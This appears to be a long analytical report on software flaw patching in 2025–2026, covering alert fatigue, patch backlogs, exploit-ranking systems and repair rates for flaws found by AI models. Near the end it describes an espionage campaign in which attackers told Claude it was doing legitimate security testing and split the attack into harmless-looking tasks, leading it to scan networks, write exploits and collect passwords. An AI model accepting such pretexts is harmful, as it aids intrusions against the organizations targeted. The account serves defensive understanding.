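Financial companies, which answer to supervisors, patch relatively quickly. In Edwards's data, insurers and credit unions combined low exposure with short repair times, and banks did well in the Moody's study. But these companies also tend to have larger security budgets and an obvious reason to fear theft, so supervision may not be the cause. Both datasets end before April 2026, so they can't show the effect of supervisors' later demands.

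Insurers could in principle charge more to companies that leave flaws unfixed. Sistany points out that to do this for software makers, insurers would need the number of known flaws remaining in a product when it goes on sale, and that companies don't currently report this number.

Contracts may spread the US deadlines more quickly. The June directive doesn't bind contractors directly, but agencies must review their contracts and decide what needs to change. FedRAMP's new rules on flaws become mandatory for certified cloud services on December 7, 2026. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

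A provider that loses its certification could lose government customers, a stronger penalty than agencies faced under the 2021 directive. FedRAMP also lets providers use mitigations, such as making a flaw unreachable from the internet, where these remove the need for an urgent patch. A high compliance rate among cloud providers in 2027 would therefore suggest that they had reduced their exposure, but not that they had removed all the flaws.

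## When do more warnings produce less action?

More warnings can lead organizations to fix more flaws but still leave a larger share unfixed. In the year to October 2025, operators in the Qualys data closed 68% more cases of known exploited flaws than in the year before, but the number of cases grew by 78%.

Security staff often blame such shortfalls on alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings because they receive so many. The term covers three problems. Habituation means people notice a warning less each time they see it. Distrust means they stop believing warnings after too many false ones. Overload means they have more work than they can do. An engineer at the hospital might click past a familiar pop-up without reading it, ignore a scanner that has been wrong all month, or believe every alert and run out of time. A fix for one problem may not help with another. For example,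 hiring a third engineer would ease overload but wouldn't make the scanner more believable.

Measures of alert fatigue often don't distinguish between these problems. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research review, defines fatigue partly by the share of alerts that staff never investigate, which could rise for any of the three reasons.

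### Habituation

People's brains respond less to a warning after they have seen it just once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at computer security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and fell further after that.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed the effect for longer in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, scanning the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed, for example by turning red or jiggling. Brain activity fell with repetition, both within a day and over the week. The number of points the participants' eyes settled on also fell, from 9.1 per image on the first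 day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight, and it fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

People who look at a warning less might still obey it, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps on their own phones every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. The share of risky apps rejected fell from 87% to 55% among students who always saw the same warning design, but only to 76% from the same starting rate among those whose warnings kept changing.

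The decline per warning was small. In the researchers' statistical model, each warning lowered the odds that a student would reject a risky app by about 2.7% if the warning's design stayed the same and 1.2% if it changed. Odds are the chance of rejecting the app divided by the chance of installing it, so a rejection rate of 87% means odds of almost 7 to 1. The 102 students saw an average of 71 warnings each. After 71 reductions of 2.7%, the odds fall to about 1 to 1, or a rejection rate of 50%, which is close to the 55% the researchers observed.

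The students may also have come to distrust the warnings, which is different from habituation, because nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app. But both groups had that experience, so distrust can't explain the 21-point gap between them at the end. Distrust or boredom with the experiment might explain some of the 11-point fall among students whose warnings changed.

Changing a warning's appearance helps, and so does a break from warnings. After a day or more without them, people's odds of rejecting a risky app were about twice as high, although that result was only borderline significant. These findings are less certain to apply to security staff, because reading alerts is part of their job and a notice about a server needs more thought than a pop-up. Emails whose design keeps changing may also look like scams.

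### Distrust after false alarms

A detector can be fairly accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. The same review credits the computer scientist Axelsson with showing this formally for attack detection.

Suppose the hospital's monitoring software examines 10,000 events, of which 100, or 1%, are attacks. It catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless events. That produces 90 real alerts and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of the 585 alerts are real. As a formula, the probability that an alert is real is:

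P(attack | alert) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%

An engineer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 85% of the time but would miss all 90 attacks the software had caught. If the software caught every attack, the share of alerts that were real would rise only from 15% to 17%. If it instead caught the same attacks as before but flagged 1% of harmless events rather than 5%, the share would rise to 48%. With the original software, fewer than 2% of alerts would be real if one event in 1,000 were an attack instead of one in 100.

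Large organizations have a security operations center, a team that watches their systems for attacks. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied 115 million alerts that one such center logged over four years, about 79,000 a day.

Many alerts that staff call false are correct but harmless. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centers. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts from most detection systems overwhelming. They then interviewed 21 people at seven centers. Most of the "false positives" the interviewees described were what analysts call benign triggers, which are alerts about something real that has an innocent explanation. For example, a tool may correctly report an outdated version of Java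 that the organization knowingly keeps because an old system needs it.

A more accurate detector would still report the old Java version. The hospital can stop these warnings by adding an exception to the tool, but such exceptions accumulate and persist, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of collections of detection rules. If the hospital retires the old system and forgets to remove the exception, the tool won't report the same outdated software when it turns up somewhere it shouldn't be.

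Distrust of alarms may have contributed to the 2013 data breach at the retailer Target. A new $1.6 million tool detected malicious software on the company's network, and security staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Attackers then stole customers' card data. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been skeptical of the alarm, though nobody has shown that this was why they didn't act. The tool could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues write that most security operations centers avoid automatic responses because they fear that a false alarm will disrupt the business.

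Staff at security operations centers disagree about whether false alarms are a serious problem. Those in a study by Kokulu and colleagues, which Alahmadi and colleagues cite, did not consider them a significant issue. The disagreement may come partly from whether staff count benign triggers as false alarms.

Staff can also be fairly good at sorting alerts. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations center real alarms from their own systems and asked which ones indicated an actual security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases but could rarely justify their answers correctly. They knew researchers were watching, so they may have been more careful than usual.

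Interviews and small tests like these don't show how many more real attacks staff miss as false alarms increase. Hospital nurses also deal with false alarms, and a nurse who has silenced the same one from a bedside monitor all night has good reason to expect another. But the nurse can usually check by looking at the patient, while a security analyst may have to search the records of several machines. Ignoring an alert therefore saves the analyst more time, so distrust could be a bigger problem in security than on a ward.

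### Overload

The best evidence of overload comes from the Qualys records of known exploited flaws, in which each case is one flaw on one machine.

| Cases of known exploited flaws | Year to October 2024 | Year to October 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 295.8 million | 527.3 million | +78% |
| Closed before CISA listed the flaw | 48.9 million | 63.7 million | +30% |
| Closed in total | 285.1 million | 480.2 million | +68% |
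| Still open when observation ended | 10.7 million | 47.1 million | +340% |
| Share closed | 96.4% | 91.1% | −5.3 points |

The figure of 63.7 million counts only the repairs that operators made before CISA listed the flaw. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) puts it next to the total of 527 million, which could mislead readers into thinking that operators fixed only about one case in eight.

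Operators therefore did far more work than the year before and nearly kept up. If they had closed 96.4% of cases again, about 19 million would have been open when observation ended, instead of 47 million. The number of organizations in the data grew only modestly, so new Qualys customers explain only part of the increase. Verizon also found that the median organization had 50% more known exploited flaws to patch than a year earlier.

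The number of cases is an imperfect measure of work, because one update on one laptop can close dozens of cases. The extra cases may also have been on machines that are harder to patch, which could have lowered the share closed even without a staff shortage. Qualys, which sells patching software, concludes that manual patching has reached its capacity.

The number of new flaws has grown much faster since then. Microsoft releases most of its patches on one day a month, called Patch Tuesday. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 5,552 flaws in Microsoft's own products from January to November 2026, up from 1,178 in the same months of 2025. Only 845 of the 2026 flaws came out before July. Microsoft attributed the growth partly to its own and other researchers' use of AI in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday*, and said it expected releases to keep getting larger for some time.

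Published totals of Microsoft flaws differ. KBY Technologies counted each flaw once and left out those Microsoft lists in other companies' software, such as Chrome. Its monthly totals include flaws that Microsoft published on days other than the main release. *Microsoft's October Patch Tuesday Squashes 1,413 Bugs As AI Supercharges Security Hardening* (Harper, 2026) gives slightly different figures for the main release. *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) gives a much higher figure for November, perhaps because it includes other companies' flaws.

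| Month in 2026 | Whole month (KBY Technologies) | Patch Tuesday only (KBY Technologies) | Patch Tuesday, other counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 662 | – | 570 (Harper) |
| September | 998 | 972 | 974 (Harper) |
| October | 1,475 | 1,408 | 1,413 (Harper) |
| November | 1,115 | 1,093 | 1,235 (Muncaster) |

October holds the record by most counts, despite Muncaster's headline. Childs (2026) put the November total at about 1,090 in *The November 2026 Security Update Review* and asked whether the exact number still mattered.

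For many operators, the work grows less than the number of fixes. *Microsoft's November 2026 security update fixes 726 vulnerabilities on Windows* (Huculak, 2026) attributes about two-thirds of the November flaws to Windows, and a single cumulative update installs all the Windows fixes on a machine. The hospital's engineers do roughly the same work for a laptop whether the update contains 70 fixes or 700. They have to make more decisions about products they patch separately, such as Exchange Server, which handles email, and SQL Server, which stores databases.

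Emergency patches could add more to the workload than long lists do. Microsoft told customers to prepare for more frequent updates that fall outside the monthly schedule and need immediate attention. For each one, the hospital's two engineers might have to test a patch and arrange another evening without remote access.

More staff and better alerts wouldn't remove every bottleneck. In an interview for *Patching and preventing issues* (Zorz, 2026), Qualys executive Kunal Modasiya said that security teams often have a patch ready but can't install it because managers won't let them stop a system that brings in revenue.

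Overload also affects software maintainers. CIS's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of programs that accept reports of security flaws, including one for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, to backlogs. Some maintainers have asked people who find flaws to slow down.

### Ranking flaws by likely exploitation

Operators who can't fix every flaw can start with the ones attackers are most likely to use. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses patterns from past attacks to estimate the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. CISA bases its new deadlines for federal agencies on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a question-based method.

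Suppose the hospital has 1,000 open flaws, its engineers can fix 100 this month, and attackers will use 10. If the engineers choose at random, they will fix about one of those 10. If they follow a ranking that puts eight of the 10 in its top 100, they will fix those eight with the same effort, though their other 92 repairs will still be on flaws that nobody attacks.

Attackers use only a small fraction of flaws. Qualys counted 48,172 new flaws in 2025 and found that 357 of them, or 0.74%, could be exploited remotely, had working exploit code and had been used in real attacks. In Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), Chris Goettl of Ivanti, a company that sells patching software, said that about 95,000 flaws had received CVE numbers so far in 2026, while CISA had added only 217, some of them older, to its catalogue of exploited flaws.

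Microsoft is patching far more flaws, but known attacks haven't risen similarly. KBY Technologies found that Microsoft had marked 21 of its 2026 flaws as exploited by the end of November, or one in 264, compared with 23, or one in 51, in the same months of 2025. CISA added 41 Microsoft entries to its catalogue of exploited flaws from January to November 2026, compared with 38 in the same months of 2025.

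The 2026 figure may still rise, because attackers have had little time to use flaws that Microsoft published in October and November. Microsoft's figures also don't represent all software, and Google's monthly count of newly exploited flaws across all companies, described earlier, rose by about 70%. Even so, exploited flaws have increased far less than published ones, which makes ranking flaws more valuable than a year ago.

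These small percentages are easier to calculate afterward than to use in advance. An operator that waits for CISA to list a flaw will sometimes act too late. EPSS predictions come earlier but can be wrong.

Operators are also only modestly faster at fixing flaws that attackers use than at fixing other flaws, according to Moody's figures reported by Poireault. Many operators may not rank their flaws, or they may rank them but be unable to get permission to take the affected machines offline.

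AI could weaken the case for ranking flaws, because a model may be able to combine several that each look harmless, as in Securin's example in the previous section. The UK institute's simulated break-ins don't show how often low-ranked flaws would matter in a real attack, because the steps in those simulations can use stolen passwords and bad settings as well as software flaws.

Many small risks add up, even if attackers don't chain flaws together. If the hospital leaves 100 flaws unfixed and each has a 1% chance of being used against it within a year, the chance that attackers use at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If AI makes attacks easier and doubles each flaw's chance to 2%, the chance that attackers use at least one rises to 87%. These figures assume that the risks are independent, which they probably aren't, since an attacker who targets the hospital is likely to try many flaws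 at once.

Scores based on past attacks may also miss a change in how attackers choose flaws. Childs argues that AI is better at identifying the flaw a patch fixes than at finding new flaws in closed-source software. If so, attackers may turn to recently patched flaws they would once have ignored, and EPSS would take time to adjust.

A chain is also easier to break than the objection suggests. If an attack needs two flaws, fixing either one stops it, so engineers don't have to fix every low-ranked flaw, but they do need to know which ones could help an attacker reach something valuable. EPSS doesn't show this, because it gives a flaw the same score on an isolated test machine and on the hospital's remote-access server. SSVC can account for the difference if its questions cover where the machine is and what it does, although CISA's version still rates flaws one at a time.

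Ranking works best for patches that need human effort. According to Goettl, about 40% of the flaws exploited in 2026 were in operating systems, browsers and similar software, where continuous patching can close them quickly. Another 44% were in network edge devices and in tools for remote access or IT management. The hospital could let its laptops install every update automatically, whatever its rank, and save the engineers' time for the remote-access server. That would also remove many of the low-ranked flaws that an attacker might use in a chain.

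### Do reports about AI hacking cause fatigue?

None of the studies above tested whether repeated capability reports make organizations respond less, so any answer has to come from the separate causes.

Habituation is probably a small part of the problem. The students in the app experiment saw almost five warnings a day, while major capability reports come out weeks or months apart. If the odds of acting fell by 2.7% with each report, as they did with each warning in that experiment, a dozen reports would lower an 87% response only to 83%. The long gaps between reports should make the decline even smaller. News coverage is much more frequent, however, and readers may stop noticing headlines about new records.

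Distrust seems a more likely reason for inaction. A hospital director who has read since April that AI can break into company networks, and whose own network still works, may start to treat the reports as false alarms. The reports are correct, but the director sees nothing to do about them, which makes them closer to benign triggers. Giving readers a specific action, such as checking a list of exposed systems, would probably help more than reporting a more dramatic test result.

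The notification experiments in an earlier section are only a rough guide to whether repeated warnings cause fatigue. A second message usually achieved little or nothing, but the operators who had not yet acted by then were the hardest to reach or had the most difficult repairs. Even a message they were seeing for the first time might have failed.

A national cybersecurity agency could test whether more warnings lead to less action by randomly assigning newsletter subscribers to receive either every capability report or a quarterly summary. After a year, it would send both groups the same notice about a flaw in their own systems and scan to see who fixed it. If the group that had received every report fixed fewer flaws, the reports would be the likely cause. The agency could also compare how many people in each group opened the notice, which would help show whether they had stopped paying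 attention or had read it and not acted.

Comparing responses to the April and December reports would not show whether more warnings had led to less action. The models these reports describe also help researchers find flaws, so operators now receive the reports along with record numbers of patches. A hospital that ignored the December report might have grown tired of warnings, or its two engineers might still have been installing the November updates.

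## How fast do software makers fix the flaws that AI finds?

By November 2, 2026, maintainers had patched 12.4% of the flaws in open-source software that Anthropic had found with AI and reported to them. These reports go privately to the maintainers and are more specific than most warnings, since each describes a particular error in the code. Companies that use AI to search their own code seem to act faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found this way in a single version of its Firefox browser.

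### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave access only to about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had equally capable models. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May 22 progress report, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in about a month. Anthropic gave no total for how many they had fixed. The partners had asked for confidentiality at the outset, partly because they feared becoming targets, and Anthropic loosened those terms in May (The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026)).

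Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anyone can read and reuse their code, and volunteers often maintain it. Most of the public evidence about repairs comes from these scans.

The model first identifies suspected flaws. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the suspected flaw and rates its severity. If the flaw is real, the firm or Anthropic checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic sends some suspected flaws to maintainers without the outside check, often because the maintainers have asked for raw findings. Maintainers who were making progress could ask for 14 days beyond the 90-day deadline.

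| Step, as of May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High-rated candidates assessed, nearly all by the outside firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those assessed) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
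| High or critical flaws patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530 reported flaws, leaving 455 unpatched. Some of the 530 were unchecked and had only the model's rating. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed serious flaws, so at that point more flaws were waiting to be reported than to be patched.

Anthropic also wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Since 86% of the reported flaws had no known patch, that average presumably covers only flaws that have been fixed, as a company's mean time to patch does.

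### From 6.1% to 12.4%

Anthropic publishes a dashboard with running totals for flaws of every severity. The May figures come from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
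| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but this doesn't show that maintainers became faster. Suppose Anthropic sends 100 reports at the end of every month and maintainers patch each flaw exactly three months later. After six months they will have patched 300 of 600 flaws, or 50%, and after twelve months 900 of 1,200, or 75%, although their speed never changed. If Anthropic sent an extra 600 reports in the sixth month, the share after six months would be only 25%, again with no change in speed.

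Maintainers as a group released patches at a steady pace from late May to November 2, while their backlog grew. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard's total had reached 421 patches by late August. Maintainers therefore released about 3.4 patches a day from late May to late August, and about 3.1 a day from then until November 2. Over the whole period, the number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, and the number of projects receiving reports rose from 281 to 680.

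By November 2, all 1,596 reports counted in May were more than five months old. Maintainers had patched at most 39% of them, and that assumes all 629 patches were for those reports.

The true limit may be higher, because Anthropic later discovered that many flaws it had reported were duplicates of its other findings. It left them out of the November totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). The public ledger, which has an entry for each finding, listed 1,654 duplicates (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026)). If a quarter of the May reports were duplicates, maintainers could have patched up to 53% of the rest. Leaving duplicates out of the November total also exaggerates the rise from 6.1%, since the May total presumably still included them. Adding all 1,654 back would lower the November share to 9.3%.

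The patched share also looks too low for other reasons. Some maintainers release a fix without an advisory, and Anthropic may learn of it only by using Claude to look for the change in the code. Some reports will never lead to a patch because the flaw isn't real, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check. Others won't because the maintainer has decided not to fix the flaw, for instance if attackers can't normally reach that part of the code. In May, Anthropic also pointed out that most reports were still early in their 90 days, but that explains less of the gap in November.

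Plotting a separate survival curve for each month's reports would avoid the problem of the growing total. If maintainers had patched 20% of May's flaws within 90 days of the report, and 30% of July's, they would have sped up, whatever happened to the overall share. The ledger is still too incomplete for this. On November 2 it listed only 217 flaws as fixed, about a third of the dashboard's number, and it gives patch dates only for flaws whose details are public.

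### Volunteers and companies

Several open-source maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity. Some asked it to send reports more slowly so they had time to design patches. Maintainers were already receiving many worthless reports that other people had written with AI. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that anyone can easily prompt a model to find a "problem", but the maintainer has to do slow, laborious work to find out that it isn't one.

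The reports have become more accurate. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called AI reports from about 18 months earlier "appalling", but said Anthropic's were as good as people's and sometimes better (Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can confirm the flaw right away. Daniel Stenberg of cURL had a more modest result. Garrity reports that of five findings from Mythos Preview, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were wrong. Accurate reports take less time to check, but they can still add to a maintainer's work because each real flaw needs a patch.

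Mozilla was better placed to respond. It released its 271 fixes in Firefox 150 in April, and an earlier Claude model had found 22 flaws in Firefox 148, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Mozilla employs engineers, chose to run the search itself and decides when to release a new version, and most copies of Firefox then update themselves. Firefox is open source too, so publishing the code isn't what slows repairs down. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, argued that the technology favors defenders, provided they can patch and get the patches to users quickly, as Mozilla can.

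Mozilla has since moved to a faster release cycle. Firefox 159, released in late October, contained 167 security fixes, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). Comparing this with the 271 fixes in April would be misleading, because Mozilla used to group memory errors found by its own staff under one CVE number and now publishes a separate advisory for each (Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*).

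Other companies have fixed large numbers of flaws in their own code. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic thinks they were faster largely because they were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. That is plausible, but Anthropic didn't say how serious the flaws were or how many the tool had found, so the 2,100 could be most of them or a small fraction. The same information is missing for the 18,000 security issues that Anthropic says it has fixed in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

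Commercial software can also go a long time without fixes. Researchers at the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other systems, and they got past security checks in a product from Amazon Web Services. All five flaws they had named publicly had fixes by late November, but many of those they had reported privately did not (Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*). Publicity may have sped up the fixes, or the fixes may have come first, since researchers often wait for a patch before they name a flaw.

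### The dispute over Anthropic's evidence

On June 8, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that there was "something fishy" about the data. He considered it a big problem that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

The next day, Patrick Garrity raised more specific doubts in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written for VulnCheck. The ledger marked 27 flaws as fixed, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 advisories. It left out the only CVE number in the original Mythos announcement. Ten flaws had passed the 90-day deadline and were still secret. He estimated that at the pace of the first 60 days, Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through all its candidates.

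Anthropic can't safely publish the details of unpatched flaws, so it publishes a hash of each finding, a long code computed from those details. Changing even one letter of the details would change the code, so once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that it hasn't altered them. However, the hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, and the dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records.

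Later disclosures answered some of these doubts. By November Anthropic had listed more than 90 public CVE records and named the affected projects. The list included the missing record, for a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and others for flaws in OpenSSL, the Linux kernel and the web server nginx. Claude models had clearly found real flaws in important software. The records can't settle Schneier's separate claim that Mythos Preview is no better at this than other models.

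Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Garrity questioned Anthropic's August figure of 91.4% valid because the ledger then contained more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). By November it had 419 withdrawn and 217 fixed. A withdrawn finding isn't necessarily wrong, since Anthropic also withdraws entries to replace them with corrected ones.

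Duplicates were a larger burden on maintainers. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unchecked reports by early October. In November, after removing duplicates and some withdrawn findings, Anthropic counted 3,225. So at least a third of the unchecked reports seem to have been duplicates or findings that Anthropic later withdrew.

The severity of the flaws remains in dispute. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. In May, the outside firms had confirmed only 62% of Claude's high or critical ratings. Agreement looks higher in Anthropic's November data, where the firms gave the same rating as Claude in 88% of 1,868 cases. But those cases include only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic reports serious flaws first, so findings that the firms downgraded are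 probably underrepresented.

Maintainers usually know best how people use their software, and Anthropic's policy is generally to accept their severity ratings. If they consider about half of these flaws less serious, the low patching rate may partly reflect sensible priorities.

Garrity had also wondered whether Anthropic would keep to its deadlines, and it did not always do so. In November, Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that some serious flaws were past the 90-day deadline and still secret, and it gave their maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the deadline these flaws had already passed was three times as long as the one that starts in January.

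### Results from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's results are hard to turn into a repair rate. Its GPT-6 Cyber model found 81 new flaws in Firefox, and OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested fixes (EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026)). Mozilla had begun distributing updates by early November, but the report doesn't say how many of the 81 flaws they fixed. OpenAI also said the model had reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and written 948 working exploits, but these figures measure hacking ability rather than repairs. A more useful case is the PHP flaw that OpenAI and Calif both reported, which took 71 days to patch.

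Google's flaw-finding team, Project Zero, gives maintainers 90 days to produce a patch and allows 30 more for users to install it. Since July 2025 it has also announced each flaw within a week of reporting it, giving the product's name, the date of the report and the deadline (Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). Anthropic keeps the project's name secret until the disclosure window closes. If Anthropic adopted Google's practice, outsiders could see which projects were falling behind, but attackers would also learn where to look.

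### Can AI write the patches too?

AI models already write patches. Claude Security drafts one for each confirmed finding, and Anthropic includes one in its reports to maintainers where possible. A person still has to approve the patches, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*.

Suppose a volunteer maintains the hospital's remote-access program and has 40 hours a month for security work. Each flaw takes two hours to confirm, four to patch, and four to test and release, so the volunteer can fix four a month. If a model writes the patch and the volunteer reviews it in one hour, each flaw takes seven hours instead of ten, and the volunteer can fix almost six. But if AI also raises the number of valid reports from four a month to twelve, the backlog grows by about six flaws a month.

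Agreeing on a fix can be harder than writing the code. PHP's maintainers were delayed because they couldn't agree on one, and another draft patch from an AI model might not have helped.

Anthropic's totals don't separate reports that included a draft patch from those that didn't, so it's unclear from them how much the drafts help. Anthropic could find out by initially sending drafts with only a random half of its reports and comparing how soon maintainers patched the flaws in each half.

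Draft patches also don't shorten the queue of unchecked candidates. By November the outside firms had reviewed 17% of the candidates. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced OSS Scanner, which skips this review and sends reports directly to projects that sign up. Testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was wrong. If that accuracy holds, maintainers will waste little time on false reports. But according to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it won't help the volunteers who asked for a slower pace.

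Anthropic says its deadlines are shorter because models can help write fixes, and because different models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so secrecy protects users for less time. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is some evidence of rediscovery. The evidence that repairs are speeding up is weaker, since the number of patches per day hardly changed between May and November.

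Anthropic plans to negotiate longer timelines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software, and for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. Under a 30-day deadline, more of the other serious flaws will probably become public before a patch exists. Operators would then have to rely on mitigations. The hospital, for instance, might have to switch off its remote-access program until the volunteer finished the patch.

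## What did organizations do after AI developers' warnings of 2025 and 2026?

Many organizations discussed the warnings, made plans and spent money. In a September 2026 survey of 1,300 security leaders, 51% said they had moved staff to fixing flaws, and 40% said they had hired security staff. Microsoft told companies to install Windows updates within three days and later changed a default setting to speed up installation. It is still unclear whether organizations fixed flaws faster because of the warnings.

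The first of these warnings was Anthropic's November 2025 report on an espionage campaign that used Claude. The announcement of Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. Between July and September 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests.

### The espionage campaign

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how attackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

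The attackers chose the targets and connected Claude to common hacking tools. They told Claude it was doing legitimate testing for a security company, and they split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then scanned networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers stepped in at four to six points per attack, for instance to decide whether to move from scanning a network to breaking into it. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

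A useful incident report often lists indicators of compromise, traces such as the internet addresses an attacker used or the fingerprints of malicious files. The hospital's engineers could use such a list to search their records for the same attacker. Anthropic published no indicators and did not name the victims or the flaws. It advised security teams to try using AI for defensive work such as detecting threats and looking for vulnerabilities.

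Several security researchers complained about the missing indicators, as BleepingComputer reported in *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). One of them, Kevin Beaumont, thought the report should change little for defenders, since existing products would probably detect the open-source tools the attackers had used. Anthropic also corrected its initial claim that the model made thousands of requests per second. The model had made thousands in total, often several per second.

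Publishing indicators would have let outsiders check part of Anthropic's account and let other organizations find out whether they had also been targets. It might not have stopped many later attacks, because attackers can change their addresses and files. Anthropic said it had notified the affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Those organizations may have received enough detail to act on, so the response could have been larger than the public record shows.

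The visible response to the warnings was mostly attention. A committee of the US House of Representatives asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about the hacking campaign. Anthropic banned the accounts involved and expanded its detection of misuse.

### What the Mythos announcement gave defenders

In its April 7 announcement, Anthropic made the much broader claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and browser. Maintainers hadn't yet patched most of them, so Anthropic couldn't describe them and operators had almost nothing to install. Only operators that were partners in Project Glasswing could use the model to search their own systems.

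The UK AI Security Institute published its evaluation of Mythos Preview about a week later. According to CyberScoop's *Here’s how cyber heavyweights in the US and UK are dealing with Claude Mythos*, the institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks without human help. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated corporate takeover in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had averaged more than 16 steps.

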